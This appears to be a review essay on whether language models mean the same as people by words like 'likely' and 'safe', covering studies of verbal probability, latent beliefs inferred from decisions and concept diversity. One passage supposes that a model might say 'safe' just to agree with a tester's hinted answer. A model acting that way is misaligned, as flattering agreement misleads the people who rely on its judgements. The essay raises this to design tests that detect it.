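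Newer models are closer to people on most words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. Every model ordered the words as people do, and the models gave almost exactly the human numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers than people, and the largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

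The human average of 37 for "possible" is misleading, however, because people in the earlier studies split into one group that put the word near zero and another that put it near 50. Perhaps few people mean 37 by it, and a model that answers 51 agrees well with the second group. Whether the model has a different concept therefore depends on which people we compare it with.

The models treated "likely" and "unlikely" more nearly as exact opposites than people do. If the words were exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. A model therefore tends to use "unlikely" for a higher chance than a reader will assume. A patient told by a model that a side effect is unlikely could be too reassured, even if the model's estimate is accurate.

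Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four small models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time. It makes little sense to ask whether those models mean the same thing by "likely" as we do, because they have no steady meaning to compare. Some errors came from misreading the question. When asked to explain its number for "almost certain", the small model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how often the wording of the question would occur in ordinary text.

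### When beliefs get into the measurement

These studies mostly limited the influence of beliefs by asking about words alone or in simple contexts. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reported much larger gaps using a different method. They had GPT-4o answer science questions using words of uncertainty, then fitted a number to each word so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. The number for "very likely" was 0.355, against 0.853 for people, and the number for "likely" was 0, against 0.655.

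Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o attaches different levels of confidence to the words. But the fitted number for a word also depends on how often the model is right when it uses that word. A low number for "very likely" could mean that GPT-4o uses the phrase for small chances, or that it means what people mean by it and is overconfident. As in the drug example, one result combines an estimate and a cut-off. Overconfidence seems the better explanation here, at least for "likely". When Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models directly, all of them, including GPT-4o, ranked the words in the human order. GPT-4o would hardly do that if it used "likely" for things that never happen. Duan and colleagues also fitted the numbers on only 300 questions from each set, so a few wrong answers could have greatly changed the number for an uncommon word.

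Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tried to separate a word's meaning from the respondent's beliefs. They showed people and models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. For the human baseline, they used only claims that nobody could check, such as that someone's boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models interpreted the words much as people did. The researchers then used general-knowledge claims, some true and some false. The models gave higher probabilities when the claim was true, though the question was still only about what the speaker thought. People's own knowledge affected their answers far less.

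Those models are now old, but the result shows a weakness in the second drug question. A model that believes the real rate is 4 may not fully accept the instruction to suppose that it is 1. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing a drug, about which the model has no prior belief, as Belem and colleagues did with the boss's pets.

Tang and colleagues also asked something like the second question about probability words. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measured heights and asked it to choose the phrase that best described the chance that another specimen would measure below 99. In their example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60 per cent. GPT-4 did better than chance on all their measures of consistency but fell well short of a perfect score on most. A wrong phrase could still come from miscounting the heights as well as from an unusual use of "likely".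 Telling the model that the chance is 60 per cent would rule out miscounting.

People's use of these words depends on their beliefs too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the event was common than when it was rare. When two events were equally common, people took it to mean a higher chance for the one with worse consequences. A fair comparison between a model and a person should therefore use the same event for both, and check that they agree about how common and how serious it is.

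### Agreement that hides a difference

Elimination begins with a dispute, but a difference in meaning can also produce agreement. If a model uses "likely" to mean 80 per cent and a reader takes it to mean 65, both will accept that rain is likely, and no disagreement will prompt anyone to check what each means by the word.

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in meetings. In its example, a technical lead tells an engineer to "learn Torch" before debugging some software, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written in the language Lua, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch. To find such cases, the paper uses an AI model that reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If two people choose different options, they may have a hidden disagreement. This works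 much like elimination, because the options replace the shared word with descriptions of what each person might have meant.

The researchers tested detectors on 300 invented dialogues with planted disagreements, in which a language model played the participants. They also studied 18 real meetings with 43 people, who confirmed 116 of the disagreements that the questions brought up. The researchers sorted the disagreements in both sets into six types.

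| Type | How the participants differ | Invented dialogues | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | They mean different things by the same term | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | They have different instances in mind | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Criterial | They share a goal but judge success by different standards | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | They assume different boundaries for a task | 18.2% | 16.4% |
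| Presuppositional | One takes for granted something the other does not share | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Procedural | They assume different methods or plans | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most hidden disagreement does not come from ambiguous words. That is right if we count only definitional disagreements, but "criterial" ones can also be differences in concept, as when two people agree that a drug must be safe but use different cut-offs. Together, the two types make up 47.5 per cent of the disagreements planted in the invented dialogues and half of those in the real meetings. The first figure partly reflects the design, because the researchers required each invented dialogue to include at least one definitional disagreement. The second covers only disagreements addressed by at least one detector's questions.

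The disagreements were hard to find. The researchers scored each detector from 0 to 100 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of its questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. GPT-5.4 scored 32.2 per cent when asked to list hidden disagreements and 49.5 per cent when asked to write multiple-choice questions. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 51.8 per cent, but the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's score rose to 84.4 per cent when the researchers also showed it the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, so it had mostly lacked information that was not in the conversation. In the real meetings, the trained model found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, and GPT-5.4 found 1.89.

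GPT-5.4's score fell to 9.7 per cent when it had to first pick the four most ambiguous expressions in a dialogue and then write its questions about those. It often picked suitable expressions but offered general dictionary senses as the options, so both participants' interpretations fit the same option. The same could easily happen in a test of a model. If one speaker's cut-off for "safe" is 2 and the other's is 0.5, asking whether "safe" means "low-risk" or "risk-free" would not reveal the difference, because both would choose "low-risk".

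None of this compared a person's understanding with a model's, although the same questions could be put to both. The method did help AI systems work together. On HiddenBench, a test of group problem-solving, teams built from a small model succeeded 24.6 per cent of the time after ordinary discussion and 35.4 per cent when the trained detector's questions prompted further discussion. However, two different answers do not show whether they differ because of a belief, a concept or something else.

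### When the replacement words are in dispute

The three drug questions can give the wrong result because they all rely on the phrase "serious reaction". Suppose 1 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug goes to hospital and 3 others get a painful rash that clears up within a week. The person and the model both know this. The person counts only the hospital case as serious, while the model counts all four. Both call a drug safe if it causes fewer than 2 serious reactions per 1,000.

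The model outputs 4 when asked for the rate. It outputs "safe" when told that the rate is exactly 1, and "not safe" when told that "safe" means below 2. These are the same answers as in the table for a difference in belief, even though the two agree about everything that happens to the patients and differ only over what "serious" means.

Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the procedure. The tester also bars "serious" and asks how many patients go to hospital and how many get a rash. Both sides now give the same numbers, so the dispute was verbal after all. A critic could ask whether they agree about what counts as going to hospital, and no rule guarantees that such questions will end. In practice, the tester can stop when both sides apply the remaining words to the same cases. The tester can check this by giving both sides a few written case histories and asking them to sort the patients.

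Some requests contain several such differences at once. In an example from *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025), someone asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She means bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that the result is too childish, the system may change the wrong thing, because the complaint could be about the colours, the lettering or the pictures.

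Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system should instead state how it has interpreted the request, including which features it considers relevant, what each should be like and which matter most. The user can then point out that it has left out the amount of text, or that "playful" need not mean busy. She can also change the whole comparison by asking for something like a museum display rather than a birthday invitation. This is a detailed way of supplying a definition. *Alignment Games* offers a framework and worked examples, but no experiment testing how well such repairs work. It also does not assume that the interpretation a system states is the one that produced its output. Its term "conceptual misalignment" is broader than "difference in concept" because it includes different priorities, as when two designers agree exactly on what makes a poster readable and playful but disagree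 about which matters more.

Another weakness of supplying a definition is that the model may adopt it only to comply. If the model says "safe" after hearing the tester's definition, the tester still does not know what it meant by "safe" before, so the second question, which uses the model's own meaning, needs a separate conversation. A bigger problem arises if the model treats the definition as a hint about the answer the tester wants. A model that believes the rate is 4 might then say "safe" anyway, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had only been using a stricter cut-off. Varying the definition helps to detect this. A model that believes the rate is 4 should say "not safe" when "safe" means below 3 and "safe" when it means below 5. If it says "safe" under every definition, it is probably agreeing with the tester.

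Some disputes also can't be restated because no replacement words are available. If a language's only predicate were "tall", two speakers who really disagreed about someone's height could not express their disagreement once that word was barred. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. In English he expects it only for very basic concepts, such as those expressed by "ought" and "conscious". Two people might agree on everything else about an action and still disagree about whether someone ought to do it. Once they have barred "ought", "right" and every other moral word, they can no longer state the disagreement, but that doesn't show it was only about words.

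This could affect the drug example, because calling a drug safe often implies that its risk is acceptable. The tester can check using the subscript gambit. Let safe₁ mean causing fewer than 2 serious reactions per 1,000 patients, and safe₂ mean causing fewer than 0.5. The tester asks whether doctors should prescribe a drug that is safe₁ but not safe₂ for a particular illness. If the person and the model give the same answer, and agree about the drug's benefits, they probably just use the word "safe" differently. If the person says yes and the model says no, they may disagree about how much risk a patient should take, which a definition of "safe" will not settle.

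## Can a stable belief be inferred from what a model does?

The three drug questions rely on the estimate a model gives when asked, which might have little to do with anything else the model does. A model could report a 10 per cent chance that a patient is ill and then recommend treatment as if the chance were 60 per cent. A tester could check for this by asking many different questions about the same patient and seeing whether a single degree of belief accounts for all the answers.

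In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine language models 16 questions about a patient, such as how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, whether to screen for it, and whether to accept a bet that the patient had it. They then tried to predict some of the answers from the others.

### A degree of belief behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder write z for the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a latent variable, like the traits that psychologists infer from questionnaires. Their main assumption is the condition that Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, under which the answers are independent of each other once z is known:

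P(a₁, …, a₁₆ | z) = P(a₁ | z) × … × P(a₁₆ | z).

For a choice between two options, such as screening or not screening, the formula is

logit P(screen | z) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient, while each patient has a different z. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief in the disease always makes screening more likely.

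The decision threshold is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. The left side of the formula is then 0, so logit(z) = −α / β. If α is 2.77 and β is 4, the threshold is one third. A larger β makes the model's behaviour change more sharply around the threshold. When β is 4, the model would screen about 16 per cent of the time at a z of 0.25 and 76 per cent at a z of 0.4. With the same threshold and a β of 1, the figures would be 40 and 57 per cent.

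When the model reports a probability, the formula is

reported probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean z. A larger φ means less scatter. For example, if z is 0.2 and φ is 15, the reports average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

These reports set the scale for z. Without them, the yes-or-no decisions would be as ambiguous as the answers about drugs. If we doubled the odds that z represents for every patient and subtracted β × ln 2 from every α, the formula would predict the same decisions but higher reported probabilities, which the tester can check.

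### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the questions came in groups of three that should all lead to the same choice. In one group, Smolin and Wilder asked the model:

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent;
- whether to accept a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise;
- whether to screen the patient if missing a case was twice as costly as a false alarm.

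If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. In the third question, the expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening gives the lower loss when p is above one third. A model that thinks the chance is 40 per cent should answer yes to all three questions, and one that thinks it is 25 per cent should answer no. The other groups replaced the 2 with 4, 9 and 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

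Suppose a model turns down the bet. It may doubt that the patient is ill, or it may require better odds for any bet. Its other answers give an estimate of z for this patient, and its answers about other patients show how high z has to be before it bets. If it screens at 33 per cent when given the rule but bets only at 50 per cent, its thresholds differ, but its beliefs can be the same in both cases. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether that would be irrational, since someone who dislikes risk would also want better odds.

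### How well one number predicts the rest

The study covered three tasks, with 500 cases in each. The kidney patients in the first task came from a national health survey in the United States. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

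Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

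The formulas also predicted the strongest models' decisions on new kinds of question. The researchers fitted them using two of the three framings, such as the rule and the bet, and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted them on two subjects and predicted the other, and then combined the two tests. Concordance stayed close to 1 for the strongest models, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence for a shared degree of belief, because a formula that captured only patterns specific to one type of question should have done badly on another.

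Asking for a probability once worked nearly as well as using all the other answers. For the best models, that one report gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance. So the number in the first drug question is probably a good measure of a strong model's belief, at least on questions like these.

Weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing, and these models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds varied little with the framing and were closer to the instructed ones than those of the two weaker models shown with it. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities.

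The strong models may have succeeded partly because the questions told them to write out their reasoning before answering. A capable model can then estimate the probability, work out the threshold from the payoffs and compare the two. Its answers will fit a single probability because it writes down much the same estimate each time. This consistency requires the estimate to be stable from one conversation to the next, but it doesn't show that the belief would guide the model in a task where it had no reason to calculate.

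A test like this can fail even with fairly capable models. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale of value came close to reproducing any model's answers. It is therefore significant when z fits many answers with one number, although a belief about one event is much simpler to fit than a set of preferences.

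### How stable is the belief?

A model's belief about a case can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per subject, and asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between rounds. An answer also predicted other answers from the same round better than it predicted answers from a different round.

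It is therefore important to say whether a belief is being attributed to the model's weights or to the model in a particular conversation. The weights, the numbers fixed in training, give the model a tendency towards some estimate, and a conversation can move that estimate up or down. If a tester compares the model in one conversation with one person, half of the apparent difference in belief could disappear when the model reasons again. Averaging over several conversations gives a better estimate of the model's general tendency, but it can hide what the model believed when it took a particular action.

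Beliefs that a model never writes down may be even less stable. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a game in which a model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models struggled to keep the same target from turn to turn.

Even a stable belief may respond oddly to evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that the models' underlying assumptions about probability were wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, for example by not adding up to 1 across all the alternatives.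 Stronger models mostly kept to the rules within a single conversation.

This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether a model's answers about a case fit together, not whether its beliefs about different things did, but it limits what a tester can conclude from z. If a model thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain and an 80 per cent chance of no rain, we could fit a separate z to each and predict its bets well, but it would be hard to say how likely it thinks rain is.

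### When reports and actions come apart

A model's actions can also reveal information that its reported probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis. If the reported probability sums up everything the model has worked out about a patient, then among patients given a 20 per cent chance, for example, those the model diagnoses with the condition should have it no more often than the others.

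The models failed this test on all four sets of patients, and GPT-5 failed at both reasoning levels tested. The size of the failure varied considerably. Adding the diagnosis to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 per cent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning level and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

Wilder is an author of both studies, and their results conflict less than they seem to. If a report is a noisy reading of z, a diagnosis is another, and two readings should predict illness better than one. The failures therefore count against treating a single report as the belief itself, but not against a stable belief behind the report. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z in place of the report, and found that the decisions of highly capable models added little information beyond z. But they had inferred z partly from those same decisions,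 which probably made the check easier to pass.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises the possibility that a reported probability partly measures something other than belief. Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, he showed each model its answer and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

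A model's choices could closely match its confidence even if confidence were purely an estimate of being right, since the model might give its answer whenever its confidence is high enough. To rule this out, Kumaran used the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than reported confidence did in four models without step-by-step reasoning. He removed the part of the reported confidence that this probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance.

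If the reports partly reflect a readiness to commit, z may too, because the reports set its scale. Smolin and Wilder tried giving z a second dimension, which could have captured such a readiness separately, but it did not improve their predictions. A single number could still capture a readiness that raised the reports and the decisions together. Kumaran's models were also judging their own answers, and a bias towards those answers could matter more there than in a judgement about a stranger's kidneys.

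*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring strength of belief from the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, which would avoid relying on what the model reports. In the reasoning models Kumaran studied, however, these probabilities were often worse than reported confidence at identifying right answers, perhaps because the reasoning had already settled most of the uncertainty.

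In the second drug question, the tester states the rate of serious reactions and assumes that this does not change the model's cut-off for "safe". Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), checked a similar assumption. They inferred from the models' diagnoses how bad each model seemed to consider a missed case, a false alarm and a refusal to decide, then added a probability to the prompt. The models became more decisive, as if they now considered refusing to decide worse, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Information meant to change only a belief had also changed the decision rule. Stating the rate of reactions could move the cut-off for "safe" in the same way, so a tester should also give the model back its own estimate for a real drug and see whether its answer changes.

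The models' behaviour was a better guide to their decision rules than their own descriptions were. The costs GPT-5 reported at its minimal reasoning level matched 24 per cent of its decisions, while the costs inferred from its behaviour matched 82 per cent.

### A stable belief about what?

All of this separates a belief from a decision rule, not from a concept. Smolin and Wilder chose the event that z is about and assumed that each model understood it as they did.

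Suppose a model uses "chronic kidney disease" only for advanced disease. The model and a doctor might agree that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having the disease as doctors define it and an 8 per cent chance of having it in an advanced form. When asked for the probability of chronic kidney disease, the doctor would report 20 per cent and the model 8 per cent. If told to screen at 10 per cent, the model would decline, and it would also turn down the matching bet. Its answers would fit a z of 0.08 perfectly, with every threshold where the instructions put it. We would conclude that the model and the doctor had different beliefs about the patient, although they differed only in what they meant by "chronic kidney disease".

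This mistake is less likely with the other two subjects, because the rules of Werewolf define who is a werewolf, and the question about experiments is only whether one average is higher than another. It would be much more likely with a concept like "safe" or "harmful".

The study also assumes that a model means by "40 per cent" what people mean, which the matched questions partly check. A model might double the odds whenever it puts a number on a belief, so that it reports 25 per cent as 40 and one third as 50. If it compares an instruction to screen at 33.3 per cent with these inflated figures, its threshold will look correct. But the bet is in points, so the model might accept it only when its real degree of belief passes one third, which it would report as 50 per cent. The question about costs would show the same shift. If the model merely disliked betting, only the threshold for the bet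 would move.

GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were similar in all three framings, which suggests that it uses percentages in the ordinary way. The check is weaker for a model that reasons in writing, because the model might first convert the bet into a percentage and then compare that with its inflated estimate. If it did, no shift would appear.

### Fitting the cut-off of a word

The design could be extended to concepts by treating the cut-off of a word as another quantity to fit. Smolin and Wilder's study already contains most of what this needs for the word "likely". One of their 16 questions offered five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and their formula for it was

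P(answer k or lower | z) = logit⁻¹(τₖ − β × logit(z)),

where the answers are numbered from 1 to 5, and logit⁻¹ turns log odds back into a probability. The boundary between answers k and k + 1 lies where logit(z) = τₖ / β. If τ₃ / β is 0.20, the model starts to prefer "somewhat likely" or "very likely" when z reaches 55 per cent. If it is 0.85, the boundary is at 70 per cent. Smolin and Wilder used these boundaries to predict answers, but a tester could put the same questions to people and look for a difference in concept by comparing the boundaries directly.

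For "safe", the latent variable would be e, the model's estimate of a drug's rate of serious reactions, and the cut-off c would be a fitted quantity:

logit P("safe" | e) = β × (ln c − ln e).

The model is equally likely to call the drug safe or not safe when e equals c. The tester would ask about many drugs and record the model's reported rate and verdict for each. A model that overestimates every rate by a factor of four would report high rates and have a c of 2, while one with accurate estimates and a stricter concept would have a c of 0.5.

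The tester could check the model's reported rates by inventing drugs and stating their rates. If the cut-off c is 2 for invented drugs and 8 for real ones, the model may be reporting rates four times as high as those it relies on when it calls a drug safe. If the two values agree, the reports are more trustworthy, though the tester would still need to check that stating a rate had not moved the cut-off.

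The extended design would still depend on the model and the tester meaning the same thing by "serious reaction". The fitted c also reflects when a model is willing to call a drug safe, which may differ from when it thinks the drug is safe. A cautious model might think a drug is safe but avoid saying so because a mistake could hurt someone. Its fitted cut-off would then be stricter than its concept of "safe".

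### Do models assert only what they believe?

In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore described a puzzle about the gap between believing something and being willing to say it. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, because it often rains without our knowing, yet it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

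In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights on Moore's sentences. They attributed each sentence to a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read a line from a worksheet and add her own comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible in that setting. This setting raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they did not. It raised their acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

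Zheng and colleagues then described Robin's evidence and beliefs in various situations and asked the models what she would say. In one, she has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it is not safe. Most of them therefore treated assertion as depending on the speaker's beliefs, even when her evidence contradicts them.

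When the researchers gave the models one of Moore's sentences and asked what situation Robin might be in, the answers often conflicted with the models' earlier predictions. Many models accepted that she might be in the skywalk situation, just after predicting that a person in that situation would never say such a thing. Reasoning made these conflicts more common. The models' written reasoning often named Moore, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a rule about his sentences rather than working out what Robin would say.

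These are judgements about Robin, so they show what the models take assertion to require of a speaker. They don't show whether a model's own assertions follow its own beliefs, because knowing a rule is poor evidence of following it. To test this with Smolin and Wilder's method, a tester could infer z from a model's bets about a patient, then fit one threshold for asserting "This patient has kidney disease" and another for agreeing with "I believe that this patient has kidney disease". If the first were 60 per cent and the second 80, the model would be willing to assert that some patients had kidney disease without being willing to say that it believed so. The model might be asserting things too freely, or it might reserve "believe" for stronger degrees of belief than most people do. To decide between these explanations, the tester would have to compare the model's threshold for "believe"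 with people's.

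## How are differences in concept measured?

People may have different thresholds for "believe", which would make it harder to compare a model's threshold with theirs. They may not even share a concept of a penguin. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts that people attach to a single word, and other researchers have since applied their method to language models.

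The study recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about ten common animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and compared it with every pair of the other nine, which makes 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

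People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so few can have been guessing. Agreement between people averaged 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But in a large group answering questions with two possible answers, pairs of people must agree at least about half the time. Agreement for one word was only 33 per cent, so the measure must be stricter than the share of pairs who agree.

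### From answers to concepts

The next step was to sort the people who had the same target into groups, each with its own concept. Suppose six people answer four questions about penguins. In this invented table, 1 means the person chose the bird and 0 means they chose the other animal.

| | Chicken or whale? | Robin or dolphin? | Finch or seal? | Ostrich or salmon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
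| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ana, Ben and Cal mostly liken penguins to other birds, while Dee, Eve and Fay mostly liken them to animals that swim. The clustering model scores every possible way of grouping the six on simplicity and on fit. Simplicity favours fewer groups. Fit is higher when people in the same group give the same answers, with an allowance for slips that matches the 88 per cent consistency. Multiplying the two scores shows how probable each grouping is relative to the others. With the study's own formula and settings, and with the score for a single group set to 1, four of the possible groupings come out like this:

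| Grouping | Simplicity | Fit | Simplicity × fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana, Ben, Cal / Dee, Eve, Fay | 1/30 | 11,000 | 367 |
| Ana, Ben / Cal / Dee, Eve, Fay | 1/60 | 12,350 | 206 |
| Six groups of one | 1/120 | 11 | 0.09 |

The grouping with two groups is the most probable, but one that puts Cal in a separate group is more than half as probable, because four questions are too few to show whether his odd answer was a slip. Each further question on which he gave the same answer as Ana and Ben would nearly double the odds that he belongs with them. With about 90 people per word, there are far too many groupings to score, so the program moves people between groups at random, favouring groupings with high scores, and records how many groups it usually ends up with.

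A sample will miss some rare concepts. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have caught only some of them. In its basic form the estimate is

S + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into 8 groups, of which 3 have one member and 2 have two, the estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 9/4, or about 10. The more groups there are with a single member, the more the sample has probably missed. The study used a refined version that also takes account of groups of three and four.

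The clustering found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician, and the ecologists' method raised some estimates to about 50. The chance that two people shared a concept was 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. Participants tended to guess that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

A second experiment used adjectives as features. Sixteen people listed adjectives, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians, answering questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were split over whether seals are graceful. The clustering found 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician, close to the first result. Because the two tasks are so different, the similar results are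 good evidence that people differ in some stable way.

### Do simulated people differ as real ones do?

Researchers sometimes simulate a population by asking one language model to answer as many different people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used Marti and colleagues' similarity questions to find out whether these simulated people have different concepts. They tested ten small models in five pairs. In each pair, one model had gone through alignment training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or another AI system prefer.

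The researchers created 1,800 simulated participants by giving each model short descriptions of a person's race, gender, home town, age and job. They also tried unrelated sentences, the same sentences with the words shuffled, and settings that made the model's word choice more random. They then ran the clustering and calculated the probability that each word corresponded to more than one concept.

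Only a few models reached the human level, and none of them had gone through alignment training, which generally lowered the probability. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues put the human probability at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. These figures are hard to reconcile with the original study, which found it almost certain that every word had more than one concept, so the two papers may not have calculated the same thing.

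The simulated participants disagreed with one another at least as much as real people do, by the study's measure, but their disagreements did not divide them into groups. In the invented table, Dee, Eve and Fay differ from Ana and Ben in the same way on three questions, and this shared pattern suggests a second concept. If each of the six people had instead differed from the others on a different question, there would be as much disagreement but no reason to think that anyone had a different concept.

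A second task gave a similar result. Murthy and colleagues asked the models twice for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. If people differ in their associations, one person's two answers should be closer to each other than to another person's. For people, the gap averaged 15.8 on the study's scale, and no model had a gap that large.

These models are old and had only 7 billion parameters each, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer ones. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reports that research on whether models capture differences between individuals is still at an early stage and has produced conflicting findings.

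Recent evidence suggests that models write more alike than people do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared open-ended answers from 23 models in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, two answers from the same model scored 0.857 on average, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit, and 78 per cent of the answers were durian or rambutan. However, how uniform models look depends partly on the method. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that changing the prompt changed the measured variety, and that an earlier claim that many models' answers fall into just two clusters did not hold up.

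Giving the same answer is weak evidence of having the same concept. Two models that both name durian as an unusual fruit might disagree about whether a fig is unusual, and two people who name different fruits might still agree on whether each fruit in a shop is unusual.

### Concepts as positions in a space

Other studies replace groups with distances. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine concepts, such as a plant, a jacket and a game, in 100 to 150 characters. A program turned each definition into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. If v and w are two people's embeddings, scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

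δ = (1 − v · w) / 2,

which is 0 when the embeddings are identical and 1 when they point in opposite directions. How widely people share a concept is then 1 minus the average distance between them. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Between 65 and 73 per cent of the variation in these distances came from particular people being consistently closer to, or further from, everyone else.

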